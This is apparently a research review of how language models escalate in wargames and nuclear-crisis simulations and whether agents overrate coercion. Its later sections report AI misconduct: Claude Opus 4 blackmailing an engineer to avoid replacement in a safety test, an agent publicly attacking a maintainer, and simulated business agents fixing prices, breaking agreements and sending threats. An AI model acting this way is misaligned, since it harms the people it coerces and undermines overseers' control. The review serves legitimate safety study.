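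This increase does not show that the models came to rate coercion as effective. The rates combine all six roles, so a Danish military build-up meant to deter an American takeover counts the same as an American threat to take the island. Harsh speeches and leaving an alliance also count as escalation, though neither is coercion in the sense of using or threatening serious harm.

The data also have problems. Adl and Williams classed 1,160 of their 3,615 games as mock runs, apparently produced by a program that stood in for the models. They could not confirm that any of the Danish or Chinese games were real, so they based their main conclusions on the English ones, but 317 of the 2,572 games in that sample, about 12%, are also mock runs. In some other games, the software recorded a friendly offer when a model failed to respond, which would make the models look more cooperative than they were.

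These problems matter even more for the games in which the United States won concessions from Denmark or Greenland without using any of the four escalatory actions against them. There were 58 such games, or 1.9% of those without a failed response. Adl and Williams describe this as a peaceful strategy that only three of the eight models found. But 49 of the 58 games were in Danish or Chinese, so models may not have produced most of these successes.

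Adl and Williams also describe a comparison of their results with how real governments behaved in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015, using the International Crisis Behavior data, but the paper gives no results from it. Even a good match would have shown only that models escalate about as often as governments do, and governments may themselves overestimate what threats can achieve. Adl and Williams say one of the study's main limitations is that no people played the same game.

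### Models compared with students

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of American MBA students, giving the models the same briefings and menus of options that the students had used in four simulations. Three were about international tensions in the Arctic, in the Middle East and around Taiwan, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States.

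In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16–33%, about the rate expected by chance. Each menu had three to six options, so a random choice would match the students' 17–33% of the time.

Solopova and colleagues also rated how severe each action was. All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. The students escalated too, but by less than Gemini and Claude, the two models that escalated most strongly in one comparison. This result is milder than the one from Lamparth's comparison with security experts. The two studies used different models and scenarios, and students are a lower standard of comparison than experts.

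The models' explanations mainly cited stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as their actions became more severe, and contained little adversarial reasoning. Payne's models, by contrast, often discussed how to exploit an opponent's weakness, perhaps because his game required them to assess the opponent on every turn. A model's explanation may therefore depend on what the exercise requires, which makes it doubtful evidence of whether the model believes that force works.

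### The missing option of civil resistance

None of these studies appears to offer civil resistance as an option. Payne's 30 options include sanctions, raids and several kinds of nuclear strike, but no strikes or boycotts by the population. His scenario about a government's survival mentions domestic opposition groups, but only because a hostile power is supporting them. In the nuclear benchmark, the only option without force or threats is "no escalation", which covers both active diplomacy and doing nothing.

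The Greenland simulation comes closest to testing civil resistance. A model playing Greenland has to resist a far stronger power, and it can appeal to international institutions or shared values. But it cannot call a general strike or ask people to stop working with the occupiers after a takeover. Czechs and Slovaks resisted in similar ways after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968, so the option would be plausible for a country facing an army it cannot defeat.

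The simulations can therefore show that a model prefers a threat to a concession, but not that it prefers a threat to organised noncooperation. A model might never concede because it favours force, or because it favours resistance and has no other way to resist. Payne's results would be better evidence of a preference for force if GPT-5.2, facing certain defeat, had been able to choose a general strike and had chosen a nuclear strike instead.

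A more relevant game would put one model in charge of an opposition movement and another in charge of the government. The opposition could choose strikes, boycotts and sit-ins as well as sabotage and ambushes. Before choosing, it would give the odds of success for each. The designers would need to set how often each method succeeds in the game. If they used NAVCO's success rates, a model that repeatedly chose ambushes would lose more often, but a critic could object that the designers had assumed the disputed advantage of nonviolence.

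## Whether the rules of the simulation cause the escalation

Payne's scoring rewarded the side that escalated further, so his results could reflect his game as much as his models. League and Dawson suspected something similar after running three games of their own for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In their games, AI models ran two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a military crisis over a long-disputed border.

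In the first game, the models set their own goals. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The models avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

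League and Dawson ran each game only a few times and do not report how many strikes there were. They also acknowledge two differences from Payne's design, and they don't know which one mattered. Their players started without assigned goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu.

The contrast with Payne is probably real, even with only a few runs. Suppose each of the first two games was run three times. If the models had used nuclear weapons as often as Payne's, which did so in 95% of games, six runs in a row without nuclear use would be practically impossible. But if their true rate was 20%, the chance of six such runs would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the games can't show that models without a goal never use nuclear weapons.

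The third game is also weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because Red's goal left little room for compromise and would push any player towards pressure. But the goal is only a partial defence of the models. It did not mention force, and Red could have pursued it through bargaining or sanctions, so something else must have made nuclear weapons seem a suitable way to settle a border dispute.

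### Reducing escalation without changing the rules

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt Rivera and colleagues' 14-day game. They used one small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, because they expected it to escalate readily. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

The researchers either lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, or added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. They ran each version ten times.

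| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The unchanged model used nuclear weapons about six times across its ten games, but it never used them when given the de-escalation instruction. Escalation still grew during the games with the instruction, but the average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

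The effect of temperature suggests that some of the escalation was close to random. Lowering the temperature from 1 to T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model would attack 10% of the time and negotiate 90% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of an attack becomes

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.2%

Lowering the temperature makes a model's likely choices even more likely, whatever they are. A model that would attack 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so 69% of the time at 0.5, so a lower temperature could make an already aggressive model attack more often.

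The 57% reduction is less surprising, because a model that follows instructions should de-escalate more when told to think about de-escalation. The reduction doesn't show that the model's assessment of whether force works has changed.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one small model in one game, which is too little to support such a broad conclusion. As they acknowledge, the game also didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals, so we can't tell whether the calmer players achieved less. Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Adl and Williams cite earlier research in which telling models to be unbiased sometimes increased their geopolitical bias.

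### Asking again, in other words or another language

If a few extra words can halve a model's escalation score, a single run is weak evidence of what the model would usually do. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models, all now out of date, as advisers to the American president in a crisis with China over Taiwan. The models answered in free text, and the researchers scored the difference between answers from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping words for synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning produced 0.37.

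All five models gave answers with different meanings when given the same prompt repeatedly. Rewording the prompt also changed the advice, even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick its most likely words. For three of the four models in that test, rewording had about as much effect as a temperature of 0.2.

Inconsistent advice is not always dangerous. In one of the least similar pairs of answers, GPT-4 did not recommend an attack either time. It recommended withdrawing a troubled destroyer for repairs and opening talks through the United Nations in one answer, and a hotline between the two governments and $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences in the other.

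Newer models also gave inconsistent answers when Jensen and colleagues repeated prompts in their nuclear benchmark. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival had only a modest effect in that benchmark, but changing the language can matter far more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise Alpha, a country competing with Beta for an imaginary resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, and the models had to choose Alpha's move in the tenth and last.

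Touchent told the models in the prompt that Alpha's leaders expected them to win, that a nuclear launch would win at once, and that Beta could not retaliate. Touchent varied how much of the resource each side held and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often four of the models launched in English and Japanese.

| Model | Language | Alpha losing | Sides level | Alpha winning |
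|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | English | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Japanese | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | English | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Japanese | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | English | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | Japanese | 100% | 93% | 97% |

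Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. The models were not always most aggressive in English. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese when Alpha was winning.

A further test separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. When Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched in 40% of the original English runs. It launched in 93% when told to write all its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway. When told to write the analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, it launched in 37%.

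The prompt guaranteed that the strike would succeed, so these launches did not come from an overestimate of how well force works. The lower launch rates in Japanese did not require a lower estimate either. When Alpha was winning, Sonnet's reasoning mentioned civilian deaths, moral cost or similar matters in 80% of the Japanese runs and 43% of the English ones. In those English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 with such language and 11 of the 17 without it. The moral language may not have caused the restraint, because Touchent chose the list of moral terms after reading the answers, and a model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

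### What each explanation predicts

Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to training text full of coercive strategy. League and Dawson suggest that the goals of the games may cause it. A third possible explanation is that models overestimate how often force succeeds. In their simplest forms, these explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
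| Training text | Escalation persists whatever the goal and whether or not there is a menu | Partly, in a few runs |
| Goals of the game | Escalation disappears when the goal is neutral | Partly, in a few runs |
| False beliefs about force | Telling models the true success rates reduces escalation | No |

League and Dawson's two peaceful games count against the simplest version of the training-text explanation. But League and Dawson also ran Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened in the game. The model had apparently repeated history from its training text instead of responding to the situation. Touchent's results are also consistent with an influence from training text, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons has many words for the survivors of the atomic bombings and for the damage. However, Touchent could not inspect the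 models' training text, and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

Rivera's game and Elbaum and Panter's version of it both had a "neutral" scenario that began without an invasion or a cyberattack, but each country still had objectives. The escalation in those scenarios is therefore not evidence about the role of goals, and it doesn't contradict League and Dawson.

The effect of goals also varied between models. In Touchent's English runs, Opus launched 90% of the time when it would otherwise lose and never when it was level or ahead, so it used force mainly when the goal required it. Payne found a similar change in GPT-5.2 when a deadline approached. But in Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched even when Alpha was about to win anyway. This could reflect a strong preference for certainty or a general readiness to use nuclear weapons in a game.

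Making models choose from a menu of options probably doesn't by itself cause frequent nuclear strikes. Jensen's models chose from menus without a score to maximise and hardly ever recommended a strike, though they still recommended nuclear threats.

The research summary in Elbaum and Panter's study comes closest to a test of false beliefs. It reduced escalation by 8%, but with ten runs, a change that small could easily be due to chance. The summary contained no success rates. It warned that adversaries might misinterpret military actions and advised planning those actions to send clear signals, which assumes that the country will take military action.

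The explanations can also all be true at once. Training text might supply the idea of a nuclear strike, a goal might give the model a reason to consider it, and a mistaken estimate might make the strike look better than negotiation.

### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games of one scenario with one fixed version of one model. The games would vary in whether players are assigned goals or choose their own, and in whether they pick moves from a menu or write them freely.

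A researcher could test false beliefs in the same experiment by telling half of the players the success rate of threats. Two versions of each of the three features would make eight kinds of game, and 40 runs of each would make 320 games. If about half of the games ended in nuclear use, the researcher could estimate the average effect of assigning a goal to within about 11 percentage points, but could estimate whether goals mattered more with a menu than without one only to within about 22 points.

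Before they act, the players should also state the odds that a threat will succeed. If the information lowered their estimates but not their use of threats, false beliefs would be an unlikely cause of the threats. The success rate given to the players would have to be true within the game. Real-world rates would have misled Payne's models, because his rules rewarded escalation.

Running one model more times would not expose a bias that affects every run. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher weighing the same steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale. They suggest comparing models with human players, historical cases and mathematically optimal play. Their proposed experiment could show what makes one model escalate, but they would need to repeat it with other models before drawing conclusions about language models in general.

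### When a model judges the results

In a free-form game, a judge has to decide what each move achieves, such as whether a country gives in when its rival threatens a blockade. League and Dawson do not explain how their games settled such questions, so different judging could be another reason their results differ from Payne's.

When a language model judges the game, its bias can affect which moves succeed. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the language of models then determines both what players attempt and what happens as a result. One of the five dangers Matlin lists is "escalation-through-adjudication". A judge that overrates force would let too many threats succeed, and players who noticed this would have good reason to make more of them.

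A biased judge could also hide the error a tester is looking for. Suppose 30% of comparable threats have succeeded in real life, but the judge lets 50% succeed. A player that gives its threats a 50% chance on average would look unbiased when compared with the game's results, even though its estimate is 20 points too high for real life. This could easily happen if the same model plays and judges, because the forecast and the result would both come from the same mistaken belief.

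Research on AI judges has mostly dealt with tasks such as grading answers, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) identifies the judging of AI wargames as a gap. The review lists several known biases, including preferences for longer answers and for a judge's own writing. In a wargame, a judge with these biases might favour a detailed plan of attack over a short call for a workers' strike, or favour plans written by another copy of itself.

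One remedy in that research, a panel of judges from different developers, was less biased and agreed more closely with people than a single large judge. A panel would help less if all its members had learned the same exaggerated view of force. Designers could check for this by giving the judges disguised accounts of real threats and real unarmed campaigns, then comparing the share they rule successful with the share that succeeded. Designers could also choose outcomes at random, using historical success rates.

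### Simulations as stress tests

Matlin argues that wargames involving language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe for that purpose). But Matlin accepts such games as stress tests of models that might influence decisions. A game can reveal a failure even if it doesn't forecast a war realistically.

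This answers part of the objection in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026). Cohen doubts that models can ever replace human players, who hold grudges, forget things and draw on far less information. The objection is strong when a simulation is meant to show how people would behave. For instance, Payne hopes that simulations can help to test alliance commitments, which would require the models to resemble real leaders. Cohen makes an exception for anyone who expects models to replace people in strategic decisions.

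League and Dawson expect something close to that exception, with teams of people and AI making decisions. They agree with Panda and Reddie that games played only by models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight. They see this as a reason to run the games, because governments will need to know what advice the models tend to give.

A failure in a stress test is more informative than a pass, because a model that passes might fail under a different goal or prompt. A tester who ran Touchent's winning scenario only in Japanese would have seen Claude Sonnet launch in none of 30 runs, but it launched in 40% of the English runs.

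## How a wrong estimate could lead an agent to a coercive plan

Touchent told the models in the nuclear game that a strike would certainly succeed. An agent outside a game has to estimate its chances of success, and a bad estimate could lead it to choose a coercive plan it would otherwise have rejected. How bad the estimate must be depends on what the agent stands to gain and what it would give up to carry out each plan.

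Suppose an agent values reaching its goal at V. A coercive plan has a probability p_c of success and costs C_c whether or not it works. A noncoercive plan has a probability p_n and costs C_n. The expected value of each plan is its chance of success times V, minus its cost. An agent that maximises expected value picks coercion when

p_c × V − C_c > p_n × V − C_n

which is the same as

p_c − p_n > (C_c − C_n) / V

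Let V be 100, and suppose the agent counts an extra penalty of 10 against coercion, perhaps because it might lead to prosecution. The agent then chooses coercion only if it thinks coercion's chance of success is more than 10 percentage points higher than the alternative's. If the true chances were NAVCO's 26% for violent campaigns and 53% for nonviolent ones, coercion would be 27 points less likely to succeed, so the agent would choose it only if its estimate of the gap were wrong by more than 37 points. For example, it would choose coercion if it estimated 50% for coercion and 39% for the alternative. If the agent ignored the penalty, an error of more than 27 points would be enough.

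| Chances of success used | Coercive minus noncoercive | Error needed, extra cost of 10 | Error needed, cost ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVCO, 1900–2006 | −27 points | over 37 points | over 27 points |
| Dworschak's smallest estimate of the nonviolent advantage | −12 points | over 22 points | over 12 points |
| Invented near-tie, 40% against 34% | +6 points | over 4 points | none |

An error of 37 points would be enormous. The models that forecast Russian captures of Ukrainian towns overestimated them by perhaps seven points.

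A much smaller error can change the agent's choice when two plans are nearly tied. In the invented example, the coercive plan is actually six points more likely to succeed, but that isn't enough to outweigh its extra drawbacks. If the agent overestimates the coercive plan's chances by five points, it sees a gap of 11 points and picks coercion. By the agent's own accounting, this mistake loses only four points of expected value out of 100. If that accounting leaves out other people's losses, the person it threatens could lose far more.

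Coercion needs a smaller advantage when the goal is more valuable. If the goal is worth 1,000 and the agent still counts coercion as only 10 worse, the coercive plan's chance of success needs to be just one percentage point higher. An agent with a very important goal and a fixed dislike of coercion will therefore choose coercion for almost any perceived advantage.

NAVCO's rates describe mass political movements, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. An agent in a firm or ministry might want a supplier to cut a price or a manager to reverse a decision. It can't call a general strike, so its noncoercive options are to argue, bargain, appeal to someone more senior or give up. Nobody appears to have counted how often threats succeed in such cases, so neither the agent nor its developers can check an estimate against a base rate.

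### Choosing the best of many plans

An agent that drafts ten plans and carries out the one it rates highest will usually be too optimistic about it, even if its estimates are right on average. The plan that looks best is often one whose chances of success the agent happened to overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

Suppose all ten plans have a 30% chance of success, and the agent's estimates vary randomly around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 45% on average, but the plan will still succeed only 30% of the time.

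If five of the plans are coercive and the agent's errors are the same for both kinds, it will choose a coercive plan half the time. If it also overestimates every coercive plan by five points, it will choose one about 70% of the time. With only one plan of each kind, the same bias would make it choose the coercive plan 64% of the time, so a small bias has a larger effect when the agent considers more plans.

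An agent can also choose coercion without overrating it on average, if its estimates are less certain for threats than for other plans. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 15 points for coercive plans and five for the rest. The plan with the highest estimate will then be coercive about 87% of the time, even though all ten plans are equally good. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the base rate, with the least certain estimates moving furthest. That is hard to do for threats by agents, because their base rate is unknown.

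### Several copies, one mistake

A second opinion helps most when the second adviser makes different mistakes. If five advisers each have a 20% chance of wrongly preferring a coercive plan, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If the advisers are copies of one model that always err together, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time.

Copies of a model give partly correlated answers. When Smolin and Wilder had copies reason separately about the same case, one copy's answers helped predict a second copy's, though usually less well than the second copy's own answers did. Averaging the copies' answers would therefore leave any error they share.

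A shared error could be especially dangerous between rivals. If two rival governments consult the same model and it overestimates how readily opponents back down, each may threaten the other and expect it to yield.

### Whether choices follow estimates

This arithmetic matters only if agents act on their estimates, and in single decisions the strongest models largely do. Smolin and Wilder told models how costly each kind of mistake was and looked for the probability at which the models changed their decision. For example, if failing to test a sick patient is twice as costly as testing a healthy one, a model that minimises expected cost should order the test whenever the chance of disease is above one third. If it is 19 times as costly, the threshold falls to 5%. Of the three models they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and the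 much smaller Gemma 3 4B. A wrong probability should therefore lead a strong model to a predictably wrong choice when it has been told the costs.

Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so that one answer could not influence the other. In medical cases, the decisions contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probabilities did not. The difference was small for the strongest models, but it means that correcting a model's stated probabilities might not fully correct its decisions.

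In games, even an action's label can affect whether a model chooses it. Sobotka and colleagues inferred a model's belief about its opponent from its internal activity, then worked out which action was best given that belief. When that action was labelled "A", the model often gave it a probability above 90%. The model was less likely to choose it when it was labelled "B", though stating the belief in the prompt reduced the difference. An agent might similarly choose a threat because of where it appeared on a list.

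Okcu and colleagues found that an agent's written reasoning strongly influenced its actions in simple grid worlds. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the agent's action tended to follow the inserted text. Editing the model's internal activity gave them much less control. It is therefore plausible that an agent that writes an argument for a threat will then make it, whatever odds of success it would have given if asked. In Payne's crises, Claude forecast its rivals fairly well and escalated anyway, which is another reason not to infer an agent's actions from its forecasts.

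### Agents that threatened people

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report describing a test of its model Claude Opus 4. According to Fortune (2025), the testers put the model in an imaginary company and let it read emails revealing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. According to the report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values.

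We can infer little from that figure about whether the model overestimated its chances. According to the passage Quartz quotes, the testers deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Accepting gave it no chance of survival, so under the decision rule, with a goal worth 100 and an extra loss of 10, it should threaten the engineer even if it sees only an 11% chance of success. The testers had also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They recorded what it did but apparently didn't ask how likely it thought the threat was to work.

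Anthropic's larger study of what it called agentic misalignment followed in June 2025 and included models from other companies. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model at a fictional company could learn that an agent with different goals would replace it, or that the company was changing its strategy. In many cases the models acted against the company, sometimes through blackmail. This study also measured the models' actions, not their estimates of success.

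Newer models behave very differently in these scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran versions of the blackmail and corporate-espionage tests to see whether structuring a model's reasoning in a particular way reduced harmful actions, but the models took no harmful actions even without it. They clearly refused to commit espionage, and in the blackmail test they either refused or ran out of space while explaining their refusal. The paper concludes that a real test of the method would need harder and less public scenarios.

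Publicity weakens a test because developers can train models on similar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike the training examples the model still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models. A refusal to blackmail an engineer in a well-known scenario may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would behave in an unfamiliar one.

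At least one agent has put pressure on a real person. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Unlike the model in the blackmail test, this agent had obvious alternatives, such as revising the code or contributing to another project, so the case is better evidence of a preference for coercion. But we can't tell from a single incident how common the preference is or what chance of success the agent expected.

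In their own simulations, Lynch and colleagues found sabotage, help with fraud and other misconduct. They caution against reading much into the rates because they were deliberately searching for failures, and the same caution applies to the 84% figure.

### How well threats worked on other agents

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured whether threats succeeded, which the blackmail tests did not. In one experiment, two AI agents arranged a meeting for their users. The researchers told one agent either to negotiate fairly or to get its preferred time by persuasion, deception or coercion.

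| Instruction | Got its preferred time | No meeting arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | – |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Smith and colleagues gave an agent one point for getting its preferred meeting time, half a point for an acceptable one and nothing for a bad time or no meeting. The coercive agents averaged at most 0.54, barely more than the 0.5 they would have earned by always accepting a reasonable compromise. Their talks usually broke down when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The coercive talks also had a shorter time limit than the others, which may have made breakdowns more common. An agent that counted only outright victories would still conclude that coercion was nearly 20 times as effective as fair negotiation.

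The researchers ordered the agents to coerce, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would choose coercion on their own. The targets were also AI models, and people may respond differently. In separate tests where one agent needed another's approval, coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception.

Still, the scheduling results suggest how agents could come to overrate coercion. If developers rewarded an agent only for getting its first choice, and did not penalise it for failed negotiations, it would learn that threats work.

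### Collusion and threats in simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. These agents have many more options than the model in the blackmail test, since they can make money honestly. But a profile of the company, *Andon Labs*, describes a prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing when they competed directly. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

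TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later earned a record average of $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* adds that the model broke 11 agreements with its competitors and included threats in business emails. The Retail Systems article does not report how many threats the model made or how the recipients responded.

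Most of this conduct is not coercion, since a cartel cheats customers without threatening them and breaking an agreement is deception. Probably none of it came from a mistaken estimate either, because the model that cheated most made the most money. An agent told to maximise profit could correctly predict that misconduct would be profitable.

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier refused on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains, a stated reason that does not depend on the chance of being punished. Opus 4.8's refusal at least partly reflected a judgement about risk, though it gave no number. If it came to think that nobody would punish it, it might accept.

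### Advice to people who decide

A model's estimates can matter even if the model never acts, because officials can ask it how likely a threat is to work and then make the threat.

Governments already use language models in military work. The US military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*. Axios does not describe what Claude did in the raid, so the raid is not evidence that a model recommended force or estimated its chance of success. xAI has also agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. Payne told Axios that nobody is handing a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

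In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay makes a similar prediction but is more hopeful about it. He expects models to help strategists explore many ways a crisis could unfold. He supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran hundreds of simulations of wars involving the United States, China and Russia. Nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose a conventional campaign. They seldom brought a clear victory, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining after severe damage.

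Those results would give a strategist little reason to think that nuclear force works well, which suggests that a model given relevant evidence need not exaggerate what force can achieve. But the results depend on the documents Keay chose, and nobody can check them against real nuclear wars. Strategists who use a model to explore possibilities can also miss any that it leaves out.

We don't know how far a model's estimate would move an official's judgement. Researchers could ask officials how likely an ultimatum is to work, show them a randomly varied model estimate, and ask again. An official who started at 30%, saw an estimate of 50% and settled on 36% would have moved 30% of the way towards the model. At that rate, a model that overestimated the chance by 15 points would raise the official's estimate by 4.5 points, just enough to reverse the ranking of the nearly tied plans with 40% and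 34% chances of success.

Such an experiment should also vary the number of apparently separate sources. Two departments that consult the same model may treat their agreement as confirmation, even though both rely on the same estimate.

### Whether values matter more than estimates

A critic could accept the arithmetic and still object that an agent's values and instructions decide whether it coerces people. The evidence from agents mostly supports this. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail more often when the emails implied that its replacement did not share its values. That detail changed what the model stood to lose, but gave the engineer no obvious reason to give in more or less readily.

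Anthropic's later training experiments support the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI assistant declining to misbehave in situations like those used to test models for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Its average rate of misconduct across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical dilemmas.

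The simplest explanation is that the model became less willing to harm people, since none of that training was designed to teach it how often blackmail works. The training might still have changed the model's estimates, for instance if the examples implied that honest conduct tends to turn out well.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model instead treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in its training text often do. This explanation involves neither estimates nor settled values. In a related sabotage test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name should not affect the odds of success.

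Under the decision rule, an agent's values can make its estimates irrelevant. If the agent gives coercion an extra penalty of at least V, the value of its goal, it will never coerce, however wrong its estimates are, because one plan can be at most 100 percentage points likelier to succeed than another. A fixed penalty gives less protection as the stakes rise. An agent that sets the penalty at 100 and then receives a goal worth 1,000 will coerce if it estimates that coercion is more than 10 percentage points likelier to succeed. A firm rule against threatening people would hold at any stakes, provided the agent followed it.

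Researchers could separate the two influences by rerunning a blackmail scenario with the secret already public, so that the threat could not work. If the model threatened the engineer just as often, its estimate of success would have little influence on its choice. Researchers should also add a realistic alternative, such as an appeal to senior managers, and ask another copy of the model how likely each option is to succeed.

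The objection is much weaker when a model only gives advice. Suppose a minister will issue an ultimatum if it has at least a 40% chance of working, and comparable ultimatums have worked about 30% of the time. The minister has already weighed the goal against the downsides, and asks the model only for the chance of success. Even a model that would never threaten anyone could put that chance at 50%, and the minister would then issue the ultimatum.
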